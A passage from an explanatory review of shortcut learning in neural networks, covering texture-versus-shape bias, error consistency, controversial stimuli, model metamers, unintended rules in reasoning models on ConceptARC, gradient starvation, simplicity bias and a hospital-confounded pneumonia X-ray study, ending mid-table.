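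The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make pictures that look more like photographs but contain contradictory cues. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%. Ten people and the four networks sorted 1,280 such pictures into 16 categories, including cat, bottle and car. The people's instructions did not mention shape or texture.

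When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. This network followed shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the original pictures.

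A further experiment indicates why ordinary photographs don't make a network rely on outlines. A network that could use only squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70% of the time. When trained and tested on the repainted pictures, it did so only 10% of the time. So small patches of a normal photograph predict the class well, and a network can get most of the way to a low average loss without learning what the whole object looks like.

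### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a forced choice between two cues measures preference, not reliance. A network may follow texture when the cues conflict because the texture stands out more, and yet depend on it very little in normal pictures. They also find three faults in the way the experiment was built:

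- The "textures" contained other cues, including colour and pieces of shape. For objects without a natural texture, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies of the object side by side, so the texture of a bottle was full of small bottle outlines.
- Style transfer covered the whole picture, background included. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all over a picture, so texture had more area in which to count.
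- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each kind of object, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The original study included two control experiments that bear on these faults. In one, the researchers filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white. The networks still favoured texture, but less strongly, as expected given the second fault. In the other, they told people to ignore shape and choose the texture, and people still showed a substantial preference for shape. People would probably have preferred shape even without the icons, though the icons may have strengthened the preference.

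Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of the 16 categories. They disrupted the overall outline by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the patches. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

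| Observer | Overall outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
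| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The second column is hard to explain if the network relies on texture alone. Shuffling leaves the texture inside every patch intact, so it should barely reduce such a network's accuracy. But ResNet50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like reliance on texture in the earlier experiment.

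The third column is weaker evidence because the filter removed only part of the texture. Using almost the same settings, Burgert and colleagues measured that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The 80% and the 28% therefore come from changes of unequal strength, and a filter that removed more texture might have done more damage. Shuffling also creates straight edges that do not occur in photographs. Some modern training methods cover or cut out parts of the picture, which may have prepared the newer networks for such edges. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

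Comparing people with networks is safer, since both saw the same altered pictures. The performance of ResNet50 with basic training dropped much more than people's when local shape was broken up, and also more when texture was reduced. It therefore depended on fine local detail in a way that people do not, whether or not "texture bias" is the right name for this. Modern training closed much of the gap without changing the network's design, although MobileNetV3 and a few other networks remained very sensitive to local shape. CLIP came closest to people on local shape and was within about three points of them on everything else.

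The cues networks relied on also varied with the subject of the pictures. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on medical images, it depended more on colour than networks trained on everyday photographs did. When trained on aerial and satellite images, it depended more on texture, which may well be the intended feature for classes such as fields and residential areas.

### Comparing mistakes

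In both of these tests, researchers decide in advance which cues to examine. They can avoid this by comparing mistakes, since two observers that rely on the same cues should tend to fail on the same pictures, whatever those cues are.

Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two accurate observers agree on most pictures by being right. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. Let p_A and p_B be the accuracies of the two observers. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on this share of the pictures:

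expected agreement = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most that was possible:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each judge 100 pictures and each get 80 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 68% of the pictures, with both right on 64 and both wrong on 4. If ten of their 20 mistakes fall on the same pictures, they agree on 80%, with both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. The error consistency is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. It would be 1 if they shared all 20 mistakes and 0 if they shared only the four expected by chance.

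The measure has little to work with when pictures are easy, because there are few mistakes to compare. When pictures are hopeless, everyone guesses. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore compared people and networks at levels of difficulty set by human performance. They used existing data on how well people recognise pictures with 14 kinds of alteration, such as blur, noise and low contrast. Each kind has its own scale, and nobody can say how many units of blur equal a unit of noise. Xu and colleagues put them all on one scale by measuring how far each alteration lowered human accuracy:

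difficulty score = (L_altered − L_unaltered) / s

Here L is the average log-odds of a correct answer, ln(a / (1 − a)) for accuracy a, and s is the standard deviation of the log-odds on unaltered pictures. On those pictures, L was 2.14 for people, or about 89% correct, and s was 0.28. An alteration that reduced everyone's accuracy to 50% would score (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6.

The scores fell into four groups, roughly those for easy, moderately hard, very hard and hopeless pictures. Xu and colleagues left out the hopeless group, where people did no better than chance, and ranked 31 networks on the moderately hard and very hard pictures.

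Which networks made the most human-like mistakes depended on how hard the pictures were. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. On very hard pictures the order reversed, and under heavy blur or noise the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Networks trained on pictures together with text, such as CLIP, did well in both groups. Pooling all the pictures would have hidden the reversal. However, the networks differed in both training data and design, so the results don't show which of these differences made the mistakes more human-like.

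People's mistakes still resembled other people's more than they resembled almost any network's. A network could also be accurate without making the same kinds of mistakes as people. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on easy pictures, but their mistakes on moderately hard ones were the least human-like of the three families of networks.

Error consistency considers only whether each answer is wrong. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, they count as agreeing. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same label. Under low contrast, people tended to fail on the same pictures but rarely gave the same wrong answer. On some moderately hard pictures, several networks shared people's wrong answers almost as often as other people did, so some of what misleads people evidently misleads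 networks too.

Error consistency is still sensitive to accuracy, as Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) point out in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. Suppose the network in the example above improves to 95 correct out of 100, and the person also makes all five of its remaining mistakes. The overlap is then as large as possible, but the error consistency is only (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23, or about 0.35. A low score may mean that two observers use different cues, or only that one is more accurate than the other.

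Qian and colleagues instead compared how strongly the responses of monkeys and networks favoured one class of object over another. They used recordings from about 100 neurons in each of two macaques, made while the animals viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes. For each pair of classes, such as boats and cars, they found the direction in the neural activity that best separated the two, and measured how far along it each picture fell. They did the same with the activations of 43 networks. Then they checked whether the pictures that fell furthest towards the boat end for one monkey or network also did so for another.

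The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet resembled the monkeys less (correlation −0.70). Adversarial training made networks more like one another but no more like the monkeys. Two animals are a very small sample, and the method assumes that a brain uses its activity in the way that best separates the classes. As with any probe, the information researchers can read from the activity may not be what the animal relies on.

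### Pictures on which networks disagree

Researchers design pictures called controversial stimuli so that two networks give confident but different answers. People then judge the same pictures, and at least one of the networks must be wrong by their standard. Tests on damaged photographs are less targeted, because nobody chose those pictures to expose a particular difference.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied this test to four adversarially trained networks. An earlier study of the same type, which they describe, gave some reason to expect such networks to do well. Researchers compared robust networks with ordinary ones on small, simple pictures, and people tended to agree with the robust network. But when both networks were robust, the resulting pictures were often unrecognisable, so people's answers revealed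 little.

To avoid this, Reznik and colleagues did not adjust pixels directly. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into something resembling a photograph, and searched for numbers that would make the picture controversial. For two networks and two classes A and B, the search tried to make this sum as large as possible:

log P₁(A) + log P₂(B)

P₁(A) is the probability the first network assigns to class A, and P₂(B) is the probability the second assigns to class B. Each logarithm is negative unless its probability is 1, so the sum approaches zero only when both probabilities approach 1. There were three pictures for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes (such as lion and race car), making 1,008 in all. Sixty people took part, and each picture was judged by ten of them, who chose between its two classes.

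Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it. The majority view of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed or on answers that people marked as certain.

This result follows partly from the test's design. The two networks compared on each picture choose different classes, and people must pick one of those two, so exactly one network matches each person's choice. The four rates must therefore average 50%, however often the networks match people on other pictures. Two networks that matched people on 99% of all photographs could still each match them on only half of the few where the networks disagree.

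All four networks were about equally far from drawing the boundaries between classes where people do. If one had matched people, their choices would have agreed with it in most of the cases where it differed from another network, and the other three would have scored below 50%. Reznik and colleagues checked this with simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, and that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

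Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures, are a better guide to how much such networks differ from people. On average, they matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. This gap is much smaller, and it probably still exaggerates the difference on ordinary photographs, because the pictures are of a kind on which robust networks are known to disagree. Among the 17, the more robust or more accurate networks did not agree better with people.

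Reznik and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer stable only very close to real photographs. It doesn't directly teach the network where to draw the boundaries between classes in the large space between those photographs. People judge pictures from that space quite consistently, but the training doesn't include their judgements.

### Inputs that a network treats as identical

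Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour. Vision scientists call such lights metamers, and *MAME* extends the term to any physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. Metamers show which information the system discards.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. Their method was similar to the one Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild their training pictures, but it started from noise. They adjusted the noise until it produced the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural input, such as a photograph of a cat. Every later layer then receives the same numbers for both, so the network must give the metamer the same label as the photograph, with the same confidence.

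People often cannot recognise the metamer as a cat. When they cannot, the network must be discarding information that people need to see one. This test is stricter than the one by Salvatore and colleagues, because a metamer has to match the network's whole representation at one layer, not just produce the same label.

The test is less informative when people can recognise the metamer. This shows that the network has kept enough information for people to use, but the network may still base its answer on something else. Metamers from robust networks are easier for people to recognise, according to a summary by Qian and colleagues, but this kind of network did very poorly on controversial pictures.

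Some of what a network discards is peculiar to that network. Reznik and colleagues report that, in the work of Feather and colleagues, other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers that people failed to recognise. This fits Reznik and colleagues' own finding that networks agreed with people more often on pictures designed around other networks. So the strangest disagreements between a network and people are partly quirks of one training run or design, and researchers would miss them if they tested the network only on pictures made for another.

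### Right answers and unintended rules

All the tests described so far infer cues from choices or internal activity. A language model's output can also include a rule that supposedly explains its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used such rules to examine reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering.

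The ConceptARC test has 480 small puzzles built around simple ideas such as above and below, inside and outside, or same and different. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) for both the new grid and the rule. They then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong.

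Given the grids as text, o3 produced the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people.

One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their code numbers and return the one with the second-smallest number. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer on the new grid, but it ignores where the colours are in the row. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This also worked, because a partly covered shape shows fewer cells, but it would fail on a pile where the top shape was sparse.

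Many of the unintended rules used the digits from 0 to 9 that represent colours in the text version. The models found patterns in which digits were larger, or odd or even, although the designers meant the digits to be arbitrary. People saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used these patterns. Beger and colleagues accept that this makes the comparison uneven. People given rows of digits might take some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. The figures for people are also incomplete, because about 19% of the rules behind their right answers were missing or too unclear to classify, and the original experimenters collected no rules for wrong answers. Leaving out the unclassifiable rules raises the share of people's rules that were unintended from 7% to 9%, still well below the models' share.

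A model's stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids followed from their stated rules in more than 90% of cases. That rules out careless explanations, but a model could still have found the grid another way and then written a rule to fit it. The rules also varied when the researchers gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times, falling into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. The overall share of rules in each category stayed steady, so these shares describe each model's general tendency better than its approach to any one puzzle.

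When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With access to programming tools, o3 produced the right grid on 29% of puzzles but stated the intended rule on 40%. For Gemini the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often misread the size of the grid or misplaced a shape, and so failed to carry out a rule they had correctly described. Judged by accuracy alone, the models would seem to understand the text puzzles better, and the picture puzzles worse, than their stated rules suggest.

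## Why training favours some predictive features over others

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline, texture, colours and background all help a network predict the label. Average loss favours the most accurate of these features, but training starts from small random weights and improves them step by step, rather than comparing finished solutions and picking the one with the lowest loss. The network's predictions can therefore end up depending mostly on a feature that lowers the loss quickly, even when another would have been more reliable.

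### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use two quantities to describe which features a network favours. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label in the training data. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it. They made features more available by enlarging them, and less available by passing them through layers of random arithmetic that a network would have to undo. A background that covers most of a photograph is an example of a large feature.

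In their main experiment, each input was a list of 100 numbers that blended two features, an intended one and a shortcut. The intended feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the shortcut's size and accuracy. Because the features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so the researchers measured how much more the network relied on it than that classifier did. When the features were equally accurate, networks relied too much on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough, they favoured it even though it was less accurate. Adding layers increased this excess reliance.

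Linear models showed almost no excess, but a single hidden layer of standard nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's size and μ the distance from each class's average to the boundary between the classes, so that a more predictive feature has a larger μ. The nonlinear network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ, whereas the linear network is equally sensitive to both. The proof assumes tightly clustered data and simplifies the mathematics of the nonlinear units, so it is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its strength.

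The same thing happened with pictures. When the colours of a circle and a square each predicted the label, ResNet18 relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less accurately. On photographs of birds against land or water, ResNet18 relied on the background more than the background's accuracy justified. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking away its colour improved accuracy on land birds shown against water and water birds shown against land. Networks already trained on ImageNet showed the same sensitivity.

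### A worked example

A linear model simple enough to calculate by hand shows how a large feature gains more influence over predictions early in training. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The shortcut is right in 90% of examples, where its value is 3y, and wrong in the rest, where its value is −3y. The intended feature is always right, but its value is only 0.3y. Both weights start at zero.

With the usual logarithmic loss, the first training step pushes each weight by the average of (1 − p) × y × feature, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. At the start p is 0.5 for every example, so the pushes are:

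shortcut: 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2

intended feature: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

A feature's size matters again when the model multiplies the new weight by the feature. After one step with a step size of 1, the shortcut moves the output by 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 and the intended feature moves it by 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. The shortcut has 80 times the effect, although it is less accurate.

The model now gives the correct label a probability of about 97% where the shortcut is right and 3% where it is wrong. On the second step, the gradient on the intended feature's weight shrinks from 0.15 to 0.036, because the examples that the shortcut gets right, 90% of the total, now contribute very little.

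Further training repairs this. The exceptions keep increasing the intended feature's weight, and after about 110 steps its effect exceeds the shortcut's, so the model gets every example right. With more training, the shortcut's share of the output shrinks towards zero. This is why Hermann and colleagues could find linear models nearly unbiased at the end of training.

If training stops earlier, the model follows the shortcut in every answer. It scores 90% on data like the training set, 50% if the correlation vanishes, and 10% if the correlation reverses. Training for long enough would raise all three scores to 100%, but weight decay, a commonly used setting that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, can prevent this altogether. The intended feature needs a weight of nearly 5 to overtake the shortcut, and a penalty of 0.01 times half the sum of the squared weights is enough to keep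 the weight below that.

### Gradient starvation

The fall from 0.15 to 0.036 is a small case of gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. Once one feature gives a training example a low loss, the network stops learning other features from that example.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this idea for a simplified network trained with weight decay on two features that occur in the same examples. If the stronger feature becomes even stronger, the trained network responds less to the weaker one, even though the weaker one is just as predictive as before.

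The researchers first demonstrated this on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate them. The network then used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training it for longer or changing the training method did not bring the curve back.

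Their best-known test uses coloured handwritten digits. The network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour agrees with the label for 80% of the pictures in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75%. On test pictures where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, an ordinary network scored 23.7%, while a network trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0%. Colour predicted the training labels more accurately than shape did, so predictivity alone could explain why the network favoured it.

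Pezeshki and colleagues found better evidence for starvation when they penalised large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that it no longer learns from examples. The score rose to 68.4% with the same coloured pictures, so those pictures were enough for the network to learn shape. However, the researchers tuned the penalty on the test pictures, which inflates the score.

An ordinary network classified hair in photographs of celebrities as blond or dark with 94.6% accuracy overall, but only 40.4% for blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues also describe a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows can already predict those moves, so training does not push it to learn chess, although the book contains everything it would need to do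 so.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) makes a related but weaker argument about language models. It treats the loss near a solution as a bowl that is much steeper in the directions that control grammar than in those that control meaning. The push in each direction is the steepness times the remaining distance, so early training mostly improves grammar. But in such a bowl, progress in one direction does not reduce the push in another. The argument can therefore explain why a model learns meaning later, but not why it would fail to learn it.

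### Simplicity bias

A feature's availability depends on its complexity as well as its size. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied features of equal range but different complexity, which they defined as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. For a simple feature, positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative ones on the other, so one piece is enough. For a complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

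To measure how much a network relied on a feature, researchers shuffled that feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. In one experiment, a single simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 249 complex ones made no difference. Similar networks reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature, so the network could have learned the complex ones.

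They repeated the test with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the pictures had no digit.

Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. When the simple feature was right at most 95% of the time and many complex features were always right, networks scored about 95% on new examples, but only 50% after the researchers shuffled the simple feature. Most networks still fitted more than 99% of the training examples, apparently by memorising the exceptions one by one instead of learning any of the complex features that would have predicted them all.

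Shah and colleagues also prove that, in a small version of the task, a network with one hidden layer learns only the simple feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for another standard toy problem. Outside such simplified tasks, networks usually use a mix of features. The film-review classifier described earlier used both actors' names and words of praise. Shah and colleagues' experiments therefore show how strong the bias can become, but they don't measure how strong it usually is.

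### How the amount of data changes the choice

More recent theory treats the preference as a trade-off that depends on how many examples a network has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training to sending someone the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels, then corrects its errors:

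total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

N is the number of examples. The extra bits are those beyond what the best possible predictions would require. The table illustrates the consequences with invented figures.

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per label | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.4 | below 3,000 |
| Intended feature | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3,000 to 90,000 |
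| All clues, including those to where each picture came from | 10,000 | 0 | above 90,000 |

More data first moves the learner from the shortcut to the intended feature, and may later move it to a complicated rule that fails on pictures from a new source. Marty and colleagues tested both shifts with handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a small watermark. Colour was easy to learn but less accurate. The watermarks were very accurate, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. As the training set grew, reliance shifted from colour to digit shape in one version of the task, and from digit shape to watermarks in the other. Across different settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

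That agreement is impressive, but part of it comes from how the researchers estimated each rule's simplicity. They trained networks on one feature at a time and counted a rule as simple if a network needed few examples to learn it. The theory can therefore predict which of two features networks will favour from how quickly they learn each one alone, but it does not explain why they learn one faster.

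Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a similar trade-off using Bayesian statistics. With n examples, each candidate solution gets a score, and the lower score wins:

score ≈ n × average loss + λ × ln n

Here λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a complex solution does exactly what people intended, while a simple one has an average loss 0.01 higher and a λ 10 lower. The formula favours the simple solution until n reaches about 9,100. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that training could settle on an unintended solution even when the data specify the intended one perfectly. The formula is for ideal Bayesian inference, and they call its extension to ordinary training a hypothesis.

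### Unequal shares of the representation

In the experiments so far, features competed to predict a single label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. The network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. It was trained to output the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is harder. After training, it did both perfectly on new examples.

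In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an easy feature and a hard one mattered equally to the output, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.

A network can use two features equally even when one accounts for more of the variance in its activations, because the output weights can compensate. Suppose the easy feature moves the activations by 3 in either direction and the hard one moves them by 1. The easy feature then has nine times the variance, since variance scales with the square of the movement. If the output layer multiplies the easy feature by 1/3 and the hard one by 1, both have the same effect on their outputs.

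Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is on as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". Each way produces different activations, and a network may mix several. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in the four inputs it depends on, the gap disappeared.

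Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up a smaller share of the representation than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that the model had to report earlier usually took up more of the representation at the output.

There are exceptions. In ResNets trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, shape took up the largest share even though the networks learned colour first. With three objects in the picture and a slightly different task, colour and texture took up more than shape. Assuming that small shares belong to complex features is therefore not enough to correct for the bias.

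Researchers often study a network with principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the activations vary most. This can hide the harder features the network computes. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Doing better than chance on the hard feature required at least four directions. Someone looking at a plot of the top two would conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

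Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness. Their training penalises the squared error in reconstructing the activations, and missing a feature with little variance adds little to that error. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. One popular method checks whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, two networks that compute the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only easy ones.

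A feature with a small share of the variance can still substantially affect the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about one feature, without changing its answer about the other, by shifting the activations along that feature's direction. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift because the activations varied less along its direction.

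### Pretraining, variety and scale

Developers today usually adapt a network that has already learned from a large collection of pictures or text, rather than starting from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that this should help with complex intended features, since the network has already learned part of what is needed to describe them, but they did not test this.

Pretraining can teach a model features before it is trained on a task that uses them. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) examined language models adapted to recognise authors by their style. The original model already encoded features such as word length and punctuation, and probes could read them equally well from all the adapted versions. Yet the versions' performance differed fourfold, depending on how they compared two texts. The difference therefore probably came from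 how they used the features.

But pretraining makes shortcuts available too. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of networks that had already learned both an easy and a hard feature. The two features predicted the new label equally well, and when both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. So making an intended feature available is not enough to get a classifier to rely on it if a shortcut remains more available.

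More varied training data can slow a network's learning but eventually let it learn a harder feature. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small Transformers and simpler networks to tell whether a hidden half of a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings made this feature less available. With 18-bit strings and a fixed 10,000 training steps, a Transformer trained on 8,000 examples scored 76% on new strings, while one trained on 80,000 scored only 50% and had not even fitted its training set. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the Transformer trained on 80,000 examples scored 100%.

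Paren also combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one longer feature that was always right. Both types of network fitted nearly all of the 8,000 training examples, but in most versions they failed to use the reliable feature on new strings when it was 10 bits or longer. Unlimited fresh examples improved the simpler networks, while the Transformers often did worse. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the design may not be the only cause. They were also slower to fit anything complicated, which seems to explain both their worse results and why they coped better with noisy labels.

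Varied training data helps more directly when it breaks the link between a shortcut and the label. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures and found that even the best often relied on misleading cues. Fine-tuning on varied artificial examples made models less likely to rely on misleading cues that were absent from those examples, but it lowered their overall performance.

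Larger models show little sign of avoiding shortcuts by themselves. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that accidental associations in training text lead language models to make confident errors, and that these errors persist in larger models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of the Tülu 3 language model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned accidental patterns from those examples, although the smallest followed them most consistently. These patterns included giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and changing the format of a mathematical solution when the question included a character's backstory.

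## How unintended features fail when conditions change

A network that relies on a shortcut works well for as long as the shortcut keeps predicting the label. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a share s of all cases, and the network is right on a share a of those cases and a smaller share b of the rest. Then

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

For the film-review classifier described earlier, a was 87% and b was 57%. If the actor's name matched the verdict in 95% of reviews, the classifier would score 85.5%. Test examples held back from the training data come from the same collection, so s is also 95% for them, and the classifier would again score about 85.5%. Reviews where the name misleads count for only 5% of that test score.

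The same classifier would score 72% on reviews where the names were unrelated to the verdict, since s would be 50%. If the link reversed and s fell to 5%, it would score 58.5%.

### Chest X-rays that give away the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from some American hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. The 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its positive labels included cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

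They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained at just one of them (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data had made the network good at comparing patients from different hospitals, but no better at finding pneumonia within either hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from NIH, so a rule that uses only the hospital correctly ranks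 a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, about 86% of the time, if ties count as half. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, and it scored 0.861.

The pooled network did better in Indiana than the networks trained only on NIH images (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai images (0.756), although Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so these figures are imprecise. But the pooled network's test score would have led a buyer to expect much more than it could deliver at a new hospital.

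An X-ray contains plenty of information about which hospital it came from. Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token in the picture to mark left or right, and its style differs between hospitals, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

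This shows that the hospital is easy to identify from the image, but not that the pneumonia networks relied on it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
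|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

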